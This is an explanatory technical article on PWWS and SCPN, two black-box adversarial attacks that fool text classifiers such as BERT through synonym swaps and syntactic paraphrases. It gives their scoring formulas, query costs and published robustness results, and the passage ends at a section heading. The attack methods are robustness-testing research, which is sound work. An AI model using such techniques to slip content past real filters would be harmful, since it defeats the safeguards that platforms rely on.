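# PWWS and SCPN: two black-box text attacks used as baselines for testing the robustness of language models

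## What is a black-box text attack, and what is it used to measure?

PWWS and SCPN are two methods for altering a text so that a model that sorts texts into classes gets it wrong, while a human reader would still get it right. PWWS replaces words with near-synonyms, and SCPN changes the grammar. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both kinds of change with a one-line film review, "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy." Swapping one word gives "I watch a smart, sweet and naughty romantic comedy," and changing the grammar gives "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy." The main difficulty is altering a text without damaging its meaning or grammar, as these examples show, since "naughty" does not quite mean "playful" and the last sentence is barely grammatical.

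*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, or probability weighted word saliency, as an attack on text classifiers. In one film review, replacing "funny" with "laughable" changed a classifier's prediction from positive with 96.72% confidence to negative with 74.78% confidence. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) used SCPN, the syntactically controlled paraphrase network, to turn "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A classifier that had labeled the original correctly mislabeled the paraphrase. Both classifiers were bidirectional LSTMs, small recurrent networks typical of the late 2010s, so these two cases are not evidence about current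 models.

### What the attacker can see

Researchers call the model under attack the victim model. An adversarial example is an altered input that the victim gets wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software toolkit for running such attacks, defines this formally. Given a text x that the victim F classifies correctly, so that F(x) = y, the attack looks for an altered text x* such that F(x*) ≠ y while the true label of x* is still y.

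An altered text is valid only if people still give it its original label. Chen and colleagues give an example that does not meet this condition. A different attack, BERT-Attack, changed "love" to "hate" in a positive review that began "I love the way that it took chances". The classifier's answer changed to negative, which was now the correct answer.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines adversarial examples slightly more narrowly, as inputs whose class an attacker can change to any class they choose, which describes a targeted attack. PWWS and SCPN, as published, are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. When the only classes are positive and negative, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label.

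A black-box attack uses only the victim model's outputs. It has no access to the model's weights or its gradients, the derivatives that measure how a small change in each input number affects the output. An attack that uses those is white-box. Each time a black-box attacker submits an input and reads the answer, that counts as one query. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) gives an example with a propaganda detector. The detector labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda, with 94.76% certainty. BERT-Attack tried 26 rewordings before it arrived at "Given" in place of "Despite", and the detector then labelled the sentence as free of propaganda, with 54.65% certainty. Researchers count queries because someone trying to get a post past a real platform's filter might not have 26 tries.

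Black-box attacks differ in how much information they need from each query. A score-based attack needs the victim model's class probabilities. PWWS is score-based because it uses those probabilities to decide which words to replace. A hard-label attack, which NIST calls "decision-based", needs only the predicted label. Having the probabilities helps an attacker a lot in practice. Suppose the victim model predicts "positive" when that class's probability is above 0.5, and a synonym swap lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60. A hard-label attacker gets "positive" both times and learns almost nothing, while a score-based attacker sees that the swap helped and can build on it.

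Zeng and colleagues put SCPN in a separate category, "blind", because it generates its rewrites without querying the victim model. The attacker still has to query the victim to find out which rewrites it gets wrong. This requires only the predicted label, so SCPN can be used wherever a hard-label attack can.

Researchers use "black-box" differently. Przybyła and colleagues, for instance, describe their setting as "grey-box", in which the attacker gets the victim model's probability score, along with a general description of its architecture and the data that trained it.

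### Why text is harder to alter than images

Adversarial examples first drew wide attention in image classification, and the methods from that field do not carry over directly to text. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change every pixel slightly, in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error, and keep the total change under a small bound ε. The altered image is x* = x + Δx with ‖Δx‖ < ε, where ‖Δx‖ is the size of the change. If ε is small enough, no person can see a difference, so the correct label stays the same.

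Ren and colleagues write down the same formula for text, but acknowledge that it fits badly. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. An attacker can change those numbers slightly, but the result usually corresponds to no word in the vocabulary. There is no word partway between "playful" and "naughty", for example, in the way that there is a grey between two other greys. A text attack therefore has to replace one real word with another, and a gradient is at best a rough guide to which word to choose.

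Readers can also see the change. Przybyła and colleagues write that "there is no equivalent of imperceptible noise in text". The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that a spelling or grammar check may catch an alteration before it reaches the model. It adds that changing individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal, whereas a small change to a text, such as deleting "not", can change what it means.

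So text attacks typically allow perceptible changes but require that the sentence keep its meaning, according to *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021). This is harder to check than whether a change is smaller than ε, because sameness of meaning is a judgement. Researchers either approximate it with automatic similarity scores or pay people to read the texts.

### The parts of an attack

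Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, break a text attack into four components. A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. A transformation generates candidate texts from the original. Constraints reject candidates that stray too far from it, and a search method picks which candidates to try on the victim and in what order. Applied to the two attacks in their published form, the scheme looks like this:

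| Part | PWWS | SCPN |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | Replace a word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database, or a name with another name of the same type | Rewrite the sentence to fit a parse template, an outline of its top-level phrases |
| Constraints | No filter beyond the list of permitted replacements | Minimum overlap in wording and minimum similarity score with the original |
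| Search | Greedy, one word after another, in an order that depends on the victim's probabilities | None to speak of: try every rewrite |

The transformation and the constraints together determine the search space, which is the set of altered texts that an attack may produce. For word swaps, this set grows very fast as the text gets longer. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) counts (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions of a text with W words and T substitutes for each, because every word can stay or take one of T replacements, and one of the combinations is the original text. The film review at the start has six content words, so with four synonyms for each it has 5^6 − 1 = 15,624 altered versions. With four synonyms per word, a review with 100 replaceable words has close to 10^70. No attacker can query them all, so PWWS changes words one at a time in a promising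 order and stops as soon as the label flips. SCPN makes only one rewrite per template. Iyyer and colleagues used ten templates for each sentence, so the victim model can classify all ten results.

Surveys more often sort attacks by the size of the unit they change. Character-level attacks misspell words ("swet adn playful"), which a spell-checker can easily detect, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022). Word-level attacks insert, delete or replace whole words, as PWWS does. Sentence-level attacks may rewrite the sentence, as SCPN does, or append an irrelevant one such as "True is not False", which should not change a sound classifier's prediction. Some attacks combine levels.

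PWWS and SCPN overlap little, though papers often name them together. PWWS changes the words in a sentence but keeps its structure, while SCPN mainly changes the structure. A classifier could handle unfamiliar synonyms well and still fail when a clause moves to the front of the sentence, so a good result against one attack is weak evidence of robustness to the other.

### How researchers score an attack

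Suppose a test set holds 100 reviews, and the victim model classifies 90 of them correctly before any attack. The attack then tries to change the model's predictions on those 90 and succeeds on 60.

- Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the prediction changes: 60 / 90 = 66.7%.
- Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the victim still classifies correctly afterwards: 30 / 100 = 30%.

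The ten reviews that the victim misclassified before the attack lower its accuracy under attack but do not count toward the success rate. If the original accuracy is known, either figure can be calculated from the other, because accuracy under attack equals original accuracy times one minus the success rate (here 0.9 × 1/3). Without the original accuracy, comparing victims by their accuracy under attack can mislead. A less accurate victim that starts with 70 correct answers and loses 40 also ends at 30%, but it is less fragile, because the attack succeeded on only 57.1% of its attempts.

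Papers also use different denominators. Iyyer and colleagues report the percentage of held-out examples that are "broken", meaning that the victim model gets the original right but at least one paraphrase wrong. In the example, that would be 60% of all 100 reviews, which is a third figure for the same result.

The phrase "at least one" makes this a worst-case measure. If a victim errs on one rewrite in ten, independently each time, and is given ten rewrites of every sentence, the chance of at least one error per sentence is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The attack therefore succeeds on most sentences even though the victim classifies 90% of the rewrites correctly. Chen and colleagues propose also reporting the average, which is the share of all altered versions that the model classifies correctly. The worst case matters if an adversary will keep trying, and the average is closer to what ordinary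 users would encounter.

Word replacement rate measures how much of the text an attack had to change. Ren and colleagues divide the number of replaced words by the number of words in the original texts. If the 60 flipped reviews contain 3,000 words and the attack replaced 240 of them, the rate is 8%. In the one-line review, the attack replaced one word in nine, or 11.1%. A low rate suggests that the text kept its meaning but doesn't guarantee it, since swapping "love" for "hate" changes only one word. The rate also isn't meaningful for SCPN, which may move every word in the sentence. Comparing the two attacks requires a different measure, such as the automatic semantic similarity score that Zeng and colleagues compute for both.

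### Two meanings of "baseline"

In one sense, a baseline is an attack that a new attack must outperform. When Ren and colleagues introduced PWWS, they compared it with four simpler methods that used the same WordNet synonyms, including replacing words at random and replacing them in the order they occur. Later researchers used PWWS as a baseline for their own attacks. SCPN was originally compared with plain back-translation, in which a system translates a sentence into Czech and back without controlling its grammar.

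It is easy to compare attacks unfairly by accident. Looser constraints allow more candidate texts, which makes it more likely that one will fool the victim model, even if the search method is no better. Yoo and colleagues therefore insist that a new search method be tested in the same search space as the one it claims to improve on. They criticize the paper that introduced TextFooler, another synonym attack, for comparing it with an earlier method under different filters, and they credit the PWWS paper with keeping the search space constant.

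In the other sense, a baseline is a fixed attack used to test a model or a defence. A researcher with a new defence runs PWWS on a classifier with and without the defence, and reports the accuracy under attack in each case. Chen and colleagues think that evaluators have picked up bad habits from research that compares attacks with each other: they choose an attack by intuition, run it, and get a single score that tells them little. They would test eight kinds of alteration separately. They also classify synonym swaps and syntax changes as variation that comes mainly from well-meaning rather than malicious users. This seems right for most of the texts that PWWS and SCPN produce. If so, scores from these attacks measure how well a model handles different wordings of the same meaning more than they measure its security.

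A weak baseline attack makes new attacks look strong by comparison and makes fragile models look robust. Invalid examples, in which the attack has changed the meaning of the text, distort both kinds of result because the model's correct answers are counted as errors and the attack is credited with successes.

PWWS applies the same procedure to every victim model, but it uses the victim's own probabilities to choose its changes, so it produces different altered texts for different victims. Two models with 30% accuracy under PWWS were probably tested on different sentences. SCPN's rewrites do not depend on the victim, so a tester who keeps the templates and filters constant can give every model identical sentences.

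## How does PWWS choose which words to replace?

PWWS scores every word in a text before it changes any of them. For each word, it finds the synonym that lowers the probability of the correct class most. It also blanks out each word in turn to measure how far that probability falls without it. A formula combines the two measurements into one score per word, and PWWS replaces words from the highest score down until the victim model's prediction changes. Earlier attacks had also swapped synonyms, but Ren and colleagues presented this way of ordering the replacements as new.

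### Which replacements PWWS allows

For an ordinary word, the candidates are all its synonyms in WordNet. WordNet groups words by sense, so a word with several senses has several sets of synonyms, and the published algorithm doesn't check which sense the sentence uses. This is sometimes harmless, as when PWWS changed "nuclear" to "atomic" in a news item about South Korea. But in a text from Yahoo! Answers, it changed "My Little Pony" to "My Little Jigger", because a pony is also a small glass for spirits, and "Car boot sale" to "Railroad rush sale".

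For each named entity, PWWS also considers one replacement of the same type that is common in texts of the other classes. Named entities are people, places, organisations and other proper nouns, and in practice Ren and colleagues include numbers. For example, to attack a positive review that mentions a city, PWWS would try a city that appears often in negative reviews. Such a name presumably pushes the classifier slightly towards the wrong class.

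Taken literally, the paper's formal rule allows only named entities that never occur in texts of the true class, but its examples are less strict. Ren and colleagues attack negative film reviews with "7", the most frequent number in positive reviews, even though one of the negative reviews they print already contains "7 or 8 out of 10".

The named-entity swap is not strictly black-box, because the attacker needs labelled texts from the same task to find the common names, as well as the victim's outputs. The swap can also change facts that are relevant to the label. One reviewer wrote "i gave this movie 1/10", and PWWS replaced the rating with "7". Most readers would probably still call the review negative, because the reviewer also begs people not to watch the film, but the attack removed some of the evidence for that label. TextAttack's version of PWWS omits the named-entity swap.

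### How PWWS scores a word

Write P(y | x) for the probability that the victim assigns to the true class y when it reads the text x. For each candidate for the i-th word, PWWS submits the original text with that single change and records how far the probability falls. The candidate with the largest fall becomes the word's proposed substitute. If x*ᵢ is the text with that substitute in place, the size of the fall is

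ΔP*ᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x*ᵢ)

PWWS then measures the word's saliency. It replaces the word with an unknown token, the placeholder that a word-based classifier uses for anything outside its vocabulary, and again records the fall. If x̂ᵢ is the text with the i-th word blanked out in this way,

Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x̂ᵢ)

The score that decides the order is

Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔP*ᵢ, where softmax(S)ᵢ = e^Sᵢ / (e^S₁ + … + e^Sₙ)

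The softmax function turns the n saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. Its denominator is the same for every word in the text, so sorting by H gives the same order as sorting by e^Sᵢ × ΔP*ᵢ.

Suppose a victim model correctly classifies a short review as positive with probability 0.90, and PWWS can replace three of the review's words. To keep the arithmetic short, the softmax here covers only these three words.

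| Word | Saliency S | Softmax weight | ΔP* | Score H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.50 | 0.433 | 0.20 | 0.087 |
| film | 0.05 | 0.276 | 0.25 | 0.069 |
| really | 0.10 | 0.290 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

Replacing "film" with its best synonym lowers the probability of the true label more than replacing "great" does, but PWWS replaces "great" first because its saliency is much higher. PWWS would replace "film" first if its ΔP* were above 0.20 × e^0.45, or about 0.31. At a ΔP* of 0.35, for example, "film" would have the higher score, at 0.097.

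PWWS now replaces "great" with its substitute, which lowers the probability to 0.70 but leaves the prediction positive. It keeps that change, replaces "film" as well, and submits the new text to the model. If the two effects add up, the probability is now 0.45, the label flips, and "really" stays as it was. They may not add up, because PWWS measured each effect on the original text with every other word intact, and the published algorithm doesn't measure them again. It also fixes each word's substitute at the start, even if a different synonym would work better once other words have changed.

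The order made no difference in this example, since PWWS would have replaced the same two words if "film" had gone first. It would matter if the victim model were less confident at the start. If the initial probability were 0.72, replacing "great" would lower it to 0.52 and the attack would need a second word, but replacing "film" would lower it to 0.47 and flip the label immediately. Because the saliency weight puts "great" first, PWWS would make one more replacement than necessary.

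It isn't obvious why saliency should help, since ΔP* already measures the effect of the swap the attack will make. Ren and colleagues say only that words differ in their impact on the classification. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) object that saliency is measured on a strange input, a text with a blank in it, so it is unclear whether the probability falls because the word is missing or because the text has become odd.

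### How far saliency can change the order

The softmax keeps the influence of saliency small. The weights of two words i and j stand in the ratio e^(Sᵢ − Sⱼ), so everything depends on how far apart two saliencies can be. A saliency can be as high as 1, and it can be negative, because blanking out a misleading word may raise the probability of the true class. If saliencies could lie anywhere between −1 and 1 independently, two of them could differ by 2, and one weight could be e² (about 7.4) times another. But all the saliencies in a text start from the same P(y | x), which cancels when one is subtracted from another:

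Sᵢ − Sⱼ = P(y | x̂ⱼ) − P(y | x̂ᵢ)

The right-hand side is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. One weight is therefore never more than e (about 2.72) times another, even if some saliencies are negative.

If one word's ΔP* is more than 2.72 times another's, PWWS replaces it first, whatever their saliencies. In the example, "film" (0.25) will always come before "really" (0.05). In a long review, blanking out one word among hundreds usually changes little, so the saliencies are similar and the order is close to a plain ranking by ΔP*. If all the saliencies lie within 0.05 of each other, the weights differ by at most about 5%.

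Without the softmax, saliency would affect the order far more. Multiplying S by ΔP* directly gives 0.100 for "great" and 0.0125 for "film", a ratio of eight to one. "Film" would then need a ΔP* above 2 to be replaced first, which is impossible because the difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

The review with the 1/10 rating is a real example in which ΔP* determined the order. The victim, a small convolutional network, classified the original review as negative with 82.77% confidence. Replacing "1/10" with "7" was enough to make it classify the review as positive with 89.77% confidence. The probability of the negative class fell from 0.83 to 0.10, so ΔP* was about 0.73. Ren and colleagues also attacked this review by replacing words in order of saliency alone. That attack changed 16 other words and flipped the label before reaching "1/10". At least 16 words therefore ranked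 above the rating on saliency, but PWWS still put the rating first.

### What the scoring costs in queries

For a text of n words, PWWS submits

- the original text once,
- n texts with one word blanked out,
- one text for every candidate replacement of every word,
- up to n texts while it is replacing words.

Three words with four candidates each require at most 1 + 3 + 12 + 3 = 19 queries. An implementation that stores the victim model's outputs needs one fewer, because scoring already included a query for the text with only the top-ranked substitute.

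PWWS makes nearly all of these queries before it replaces any words. Even if a candidate replacement flips the label during scoring, the published algorithm finishes scoring, sorts the words by score, and then starts replacing them from the top of the list.

Maheshwary and colleagues found that PWWS made an average of 1,584 queries per text when attacking BERT on IMDB film reviews, and 1,014 on Yelp restaurant reviews. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and studies in the following years often attacked it. The IMDB reviews in their data averaged 215 words, so blanking out words can account for only about 215 of the 1,584 queries. PWWS replaced about 5% of the words, which adds roughly 11 more. It must have used the remaining 85% or so of the queries to try out synonyms. Dropping the saliency measurement would therefore reduce the number of queries only slightly on long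 texts.

Their own attack saves queries when testing synonyms by grouping altered texts that are nearly the same in meaning and submitting only one from each group. It also estimates the importance of words with a separate model that the attacker trains on other data. On IMDB, this reduced the average to 563 queries, while the success rate fell only from 97.5% to 96.4%. However, the attack changed 7.5% of the words instead of 5.2%. The saving matters to an attacker limited to 1,000 queries per text, because the average PWWS attack on an IMDB review needs more than that.

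### The original results

Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on IMDB reviews (positive or negative), AG's News (four topics), and Yahoo! Answers (ten topics). They attacked LSTMs and convolutional networks (CNNs) that took either words or characters as input. All were small models from the late 2010s.

They compared PWWS with four other attacks. The random attack replaces words with randomly chosen synonyms. The gradient attack is a white-box method that uses the victim model's gradients to estimate which synonym will change the output most. The other two choose substitutes by the same rule as PWWS and differ only in the order of replacement. One replaces words in the order they appear in the text, and the other ranks them by saliency alone. The table gives the victim models' accuracy before any attack and after each of the five.

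| Victim | Before | PWWS | Saliency order | Text order | Gradient | Random | Words PWWS replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-CNN | 86.55% | 5.50% | 9.64% | 10.00% | 37.43% | 45.36% | 3.81% |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 84.86% | 2.00% | 3.93% | 3.57% | 14.57% | 37.79% | 3.38% |
| AG's News, character-CNN | 89.70% | 56.30% | 62.45% | 58.50% | 72.14% | 67.80% | 18.93% |
| AG's News, word-CNN | 90.56% | 56.72% | 59.70% | 60.70% | 73.63% | 74.13% | 16.76% |
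| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.00% | 53.00% | 62.50% | 62.50% | 73.80% | 74.50% | 35.10% |
| Yahoo! Answers, word-CNN | 96.01% | 57.71% | 66.67% | 69.15% | 80.10% | 82.09% | 25.43% |

In every row of the table, accuracy was lowest under PWWS. The largest fall was 82.86 points, for the LSTM on IMDB. The paper's introduction gives a reduction of "up to 84.03%", which matches no figure in the table. The paper's average fall for IMDB, 81.05 points, is the same as the fall for the word-CNN alone, but the mean for the two models attacked on IMDB is 81.96.

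Most of the attack's strength comes from choosing a good synonym. Replacing words in text order with the best synonym for each reduced the IMDB word-CNN's accuracy to 10.00%, compared with 45.36% for random synonyms. Using PWWS's order reduced it by another 4.5 points. The choice of synonym mattered more than the order for all six victim models, although the two effects were close on Yahoo! Answers. PWWS reduced accuracy by 1.6 to 9.5 points more than the better of the two rival orders.

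The order of replacement had a larger effect on how many words the attack changed, at least for one victim model. Against the word-CNN on IMDB, PWWS replaced 3.81% of the words, compared with 14.38% in saliency order. The gap was much smaller for the LSTM on IMDB, where PWWS replaced 3.38%, compared with 4.34% in text order. On AG's News and Yahoo! Answers, PWWS replaced between 2 and 5 percentage points fewer words than any alternative.

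The order should affect the number of changes more than the success rate. When every word's substitute is fixed in advance, all orders end in the same fully altered text. If that text fools the victim, every order eventually succeeds, and a good order needs fewer changes. The order affects whether the attack succeeds only when some partly altered text fools the victim and the fully altered one doesn't. The gaps of about 9 points on Yahoo! Answers suggest that this was fairly common there, perhaps because with ten classes there are more wrong labels that a partly altered text could receive.

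PWWS did much better on IMDB than on the other datasets. The accuracies imply success rates of about 94% and 98% on IMDB, and between 37% and 42% elsewhere. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, but IMDB reviews are also long, which gives an attack more words to work with, and their data can't separate the two explanations. Later results favour the number of classes. In *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022), Lee, Moon and colleagues ran PWWS against BERT on two datasets of short texts. It succeeded on 82.0% of film reviews, which had two classes, but on only 57.1% of AG's News items. However, a review's sentiment may also depend on just one or two adjectives, while words throughout a news item indicate its topic.

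Ren and colleagues also tested whether the altered texts fool models that the attack never queried. They generated adversarial examples against the IMDB word-CNN and gave them to three other classifiers: a CNN with one more layer, a CNN with different word embeddings, and the bidirectional LSTM. The examples lowered the accuracy of these models as well, but on two of the three, PWWS did slightly worse than the other attacks. This is to be expected, because PWWS stops as soon as the label flips, so its texts are changed just enough to fool the original model and may not fool another. When every method had to replace 10% of the words, PWWS transferred clearly better than the others. An attacker is therefore more likely to fool an unseen model by continuing to replace words after the label flips, although this preserves less of the meaning.

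### Does the ordering help?

Yoo and colleagues ran the most direct test, attacking BERT with several search methods that all chose from the same WordNet synonyms under the same filters. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. Their version of PWWS chooses each substitute again, based on the altered text, when it reaches that word, so the experiment tests PWWS's replacement order rather than the exact 2019 algorithm.

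One of the alternatives, full greedy search, tries every permitted replacement of every remaining word at each step and keeps the best one. It does not rank the words in advance. The table shows the results on long Yelp reviews and on MR, a set of short film reviews. The shares of words changed are calculated only from texts on which all the methods succeeded.

| Order | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | Yelp: words changed | MR: success | MR: queries | MR: words changed |
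|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 58.2% | 395 | 6.1% | 58.2% | 71 | 10.8% |
| Saliency alone | 55.3% | 232 | 9.0% | 55.6% | 40 | 14.1% |
| Random | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% | 53.4% | 24 | 17.3% |
| Full greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% | 59.4% | 69 | 10.3% |

PWWS's success rate is only 4 or 5 percentage points higher than that of a random order, and it needs about three times as many queries. On MR, where Yoo and colleagues attacked 500 reviews, PWWS succeeded on 13 more than saliency alone did. Its advantage is much clearer in the number of words changed. A random order changes nearly twice as many words as PWWS on Yelp and over 50% more on MR.

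Yoo and colleagues conclude that PWWS succeeds less often than full greedy search and uses more queries than ranking by saliency. This criticism is fair for short texts. PWWS made more queries than full greedy search in 8 of their 15 experiments, and all eight were on datasets of short texts. The first round of full greedy search tries every candidate once, which is exactly what PWWS does to find its ΔP* values, but PWWS also needs queries to compute the saliencies. If one or two swaps are enough to flip the label, full greedy search finishes after a round or two and can use fewer queries. For long texts, the criticism seems harsh, because full greedy search repeats its whole round for every word it changes. On Yelp, it needed almost four times as many queries as PWWS for a success rate 5 points higher.

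The order mattered much more when Yoo and colleagues took the replacements from HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning. On MR, PWWS succeeded on 73.6% of the reviews, compared with 53.6% for saliency alone and 48.8% for a random order. This is probably because the filter on whole-text similarity limits how much the text can change. Each replacement uses up some of the allowed difference, so an attack that starts with unimportant words may reach the limit before it gets to the important ones.

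These figures also suggest that PWWS's effectiveness comes mainly from the fall in probability, not from saliency. Ranking by saliency alone was only a little better than a random order. Full greedy search, which ignores saliency and uses only the fall in probability, did best of the four methods with 78.6%. Ranking by ΔP* without the saliency weight would settle the question, but neither Ren and colleagues nor Yoo and colleagues tested it. Because the softmax greatly limits the effect of saliency, such a ranking would probably perform about as well as PWWS.

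With looser filters, the order in which words are replaced affects the success rate less than it affects how many words are changed. Maheshwary and colleagues kept the WordNet synonyms and the part-of-speech rule but dropped the similarity filter. On IMDB reviews, PWWS succeeded 97.5% of the time and changed 5.2% of the words. A random order needed only a third of the queries and succeeded 90.5% of the time, but it changed 13.3% of the words. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, removed all the filters and let the attacks replace each word with any of its 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding space. On MR, PWWS and a random order both succeeded on 99.6% of the reviews, but PWWS changed 10.0% of the words and the random order changed 20.2%.

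Berger and colleagues also picked the substitutes at random, going through the text repeatedly and keeping any change that lowered the probability of the true class. This attack succeeded on 98.7% of the reviews with an average of 16 queries, compared with 894 for PWWS. However, it changed 37.5% of the words, so the reviews may well have lost their meaning.

Berger and colleagues also found that the choice of search method makes little difference when the filters are very strict. Yoo and colleagues had run another set of experiments with embedding neighbours, in which a replacement had to have a similarity of at least 0.9 with the original word. Berger and colleagues calculated that the average word in that embedding space has 0.72 such neighbours. Many words have none, so the attack has few choices to make. In this setting PWWS succeeded on 18.6% of the MR reviews, and replacing words in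 a random order succeeded on 16.8%. Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's filters are too strict and its victim models too easy to fool for a meaningful comparison of search methods.

A tester who only wants to know whether some combination of synonyms will fool a model could therefore often replace words in a random order and save most of the queries. The advantage of PWWS is that it needs fewer replacements, each of which could damage the meaning or grammar.

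### What a single pass misses

PWWS goes through the text once and never revises a choice. A text with three words and four synonyms for each has 5³ = 125 possible versions, including the original. PWWS submits at most 15 of them: the original, the 12 with a single change, one with two changes and one with three. The number it tries grows only in proportion to the number of words, so it tries a smaller share of the possible versions as texts get longer.

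PWWS tends to miss words that matter only in combination. For example, a review might call a film both "brilliant" and "superb". If either word alone is enough to keep the prediction positive, replacing or blanking out just one of them hardly lowers the probability. Both words get low scores, although replacing the pair might flip the label. PWWS will get to them eventually if it keeps going, but by then it will have changed many other words, and it will use the synonyms that worked best when each word was tested alone.

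Lee and colleagues measured what PWWS misses by giving a different search method the same WordNet synonyms. Their method, based on Bayesian optimization, fits a statistical model to the victim's outputs so far, uses it to estimate which positions in the text matter, and submits the versions that look most promising. It can return to a word it has already changed. Once it has fooled the victim, it looks for a similar text with fewer changes that still fools it.

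Against BERT on AG's News, this search succeeded on 77.4% of the texts, compared with 57.1% for PWWS, and needed 217 queries on average instead of 367. On IMDB, PWWS already succeeded 97.6% of the time, which left little room to improve the success rate, but the number of queries fell from 1,672 to 449. Both methods changed about the same share of words, so the gains did not come from changing more of the text.

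Yoo and colleagues saw a similar gap on Yelp, where PWWS reached 58.2% and particle swarm optimization, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines them, reached 74.9%. Particle swarm optimization took nearly 29,000 queries per text, so it is useful mainly for finding what an attack that uses fewer queries misses.

Lee and colleagues also report that, out of 500 texts from AG's News, PWWS fooled BERT on 267 and the Bayesian search fooled it on 363, with 262 texts in common. PWWS therefore succeeded on 5 texts that the Bayesian search missed, but missed 101 that it found. Some combination of the permitted synonyms fooled the model on each of those 101 texts, so a tester who relied on PWWS alone would have wrongly counted them as robust to synonym replacement.

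## How does SCPN rewrite a sentence into a different grammatical form?

SCPN is a neural network that takes a sentence and a description of a grammatical form, and paraphrases the sentence in that form. PWWS needs only a synonym database and a victim model, but SCPN must first learn to paraphrase. Iyyer and colleagues trained it on pairs of English sentences with roughly the same meaning, and used a parser to identify the grammatical form of each sentence. This training does not depend on which classifier the network will later attack.

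### Paraphrases from machine translation

The pairs come from ParaNMT-50M, a dataset that Wieting and Gimpel (2017) built from CzEng, a corpus of over 51 million sentences in both Czech and English. They used a translation program to translate the Czech sentences into English, then paired each translation with the corpus's own English sentence. The translation took more than 10,000 hours of GPU time.

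Wieting and Gimpel chose CzEng over three other corpora partly because its sentences are short, at 13 words on average, and vary more in structure. Much of CzEng is film subtitles. The proceedings of the European Parliament were the most repetitive of the four corpora.

Some of the pairs are only loose paraphrases, such as "so, what's half an hour?" and "half an hour won't kill you." Two experts rated a sample of 500 pairs, and Wieting and Gimpel estimate from the ratings that about 30 million pairs are strong paraphrases. Roughly two pairs in five are therefore weaker, which may be one reason SCPN's own paraphrases sometimes change the meaning of a sentence.

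Many pairs differ in grammar as well as wording. In an example from Iyyer's lecture slides, *Paraphrase generation* (2020), a question that starts "are you sure that's not a topic for you to discuss" is paired with "isn't that more a topic for your priest?" To learn from such differences, the network needs a label for the grammatical form of each sentence. Iyyer first tried hand-written rules, such as one that detects a change from active to passive. The rules were easy to write but covered little of the variety in the data, so Iyyer and colleagues used an automatic parser instead.

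### Parses and templates

A constituency parse is a tree that divides a sentence into nested phrases. To feed it to a network, Iyyer and colleagues remove the words and write the tree as a string of labels and brackets, which they call a linearised parse. For "She drove home." the string is

`(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))`

S is the whole sentence, which contains a noun phrase (NP), a verb phrase (VP) and a full stop. The noun phrase is a single pronoun (PRP), "She". The verb phrase contains a past-tense verb (VBD), "drove", and another noun phrase, which is a single noun (NN), "home".

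A parse template is the top two levels of this tree, here `(S(NP)(VP)(.))`. It shows only that the sentence has a subject followed by a verb phrase. The sentence "My old neighbour sold his car to a dentist." has the same template but a much longer parse.

Each training pair consists of two sentences, s₁ and s₂. The network receives s₁ and p₂, the parse of s₂, and learns to produce s₂. Iyyer and colleagues also trained it on every pair in reverse. Otherwise the network would only learn to write machine translations, and would pick up patterns typical of the translation program's output.

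### The network

SCPN is built like the translation systems of its time. An encoder, a bidirectional LSTM, reads the source sentence in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each word, called a state. A decoder, a two-layer LSTM, then writes the paraphrase one word at a time. (Both actually work on word fragments, so that they can handle rare words.) At step t the decoder computes its own new state:

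hₜ = LSTM([wₜ₋₁; aₜ; zₜ])

The semicolons mean that the three inputs are joined end to end.

- wₜ₋₁ is the embedding of the previous word of the paraphrase.
- aₜ is a weighted average of the encoder's states, in which the most relevant words of the source sentence get the most weight. This weighting is called attention.
- zₜ is a weighted average of the same kind, taken over the target parse.

The first two inputs are standard in translation. Iyyer and colleagues added zₜ to control the grammar. A separate LSTM reads the linearised parse and produces a state qⱼ for each symbol. The decoder's previous state determines how much weight each symbol gets:

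zₜ = Σⱼ βₜⱼ qⱼ, where βₜⱼ = softmax(hₜ₋₁ᵀ W qⱼ) over all symbols j

W is a matrix that the network learns. Because the weights change at every step, the decoder can use one part of the parse while it writes the opening phrase and another part later. Iyyer and colleagues thought a linearised parse, which can have hundreds of symbols, was too long to compress into one fixed list of numbers, although that would have been simpler.

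The decoder also has a copy mechanism, which lets it take a word directly from the source sentence. This is useful for names and other words outside its vocabulary.

To see what zₜ contributes, Iyyer and colleagues trained a version without it, using paraphrases alone. This version tended to keep the input's grammar. Its output had the same template as its input in 38.6% of cases, and often only a word or two had changed. Their baseline, plain back-translation through Czech, kept the input's template in 28.7% of cases.

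### From a template to a full parse

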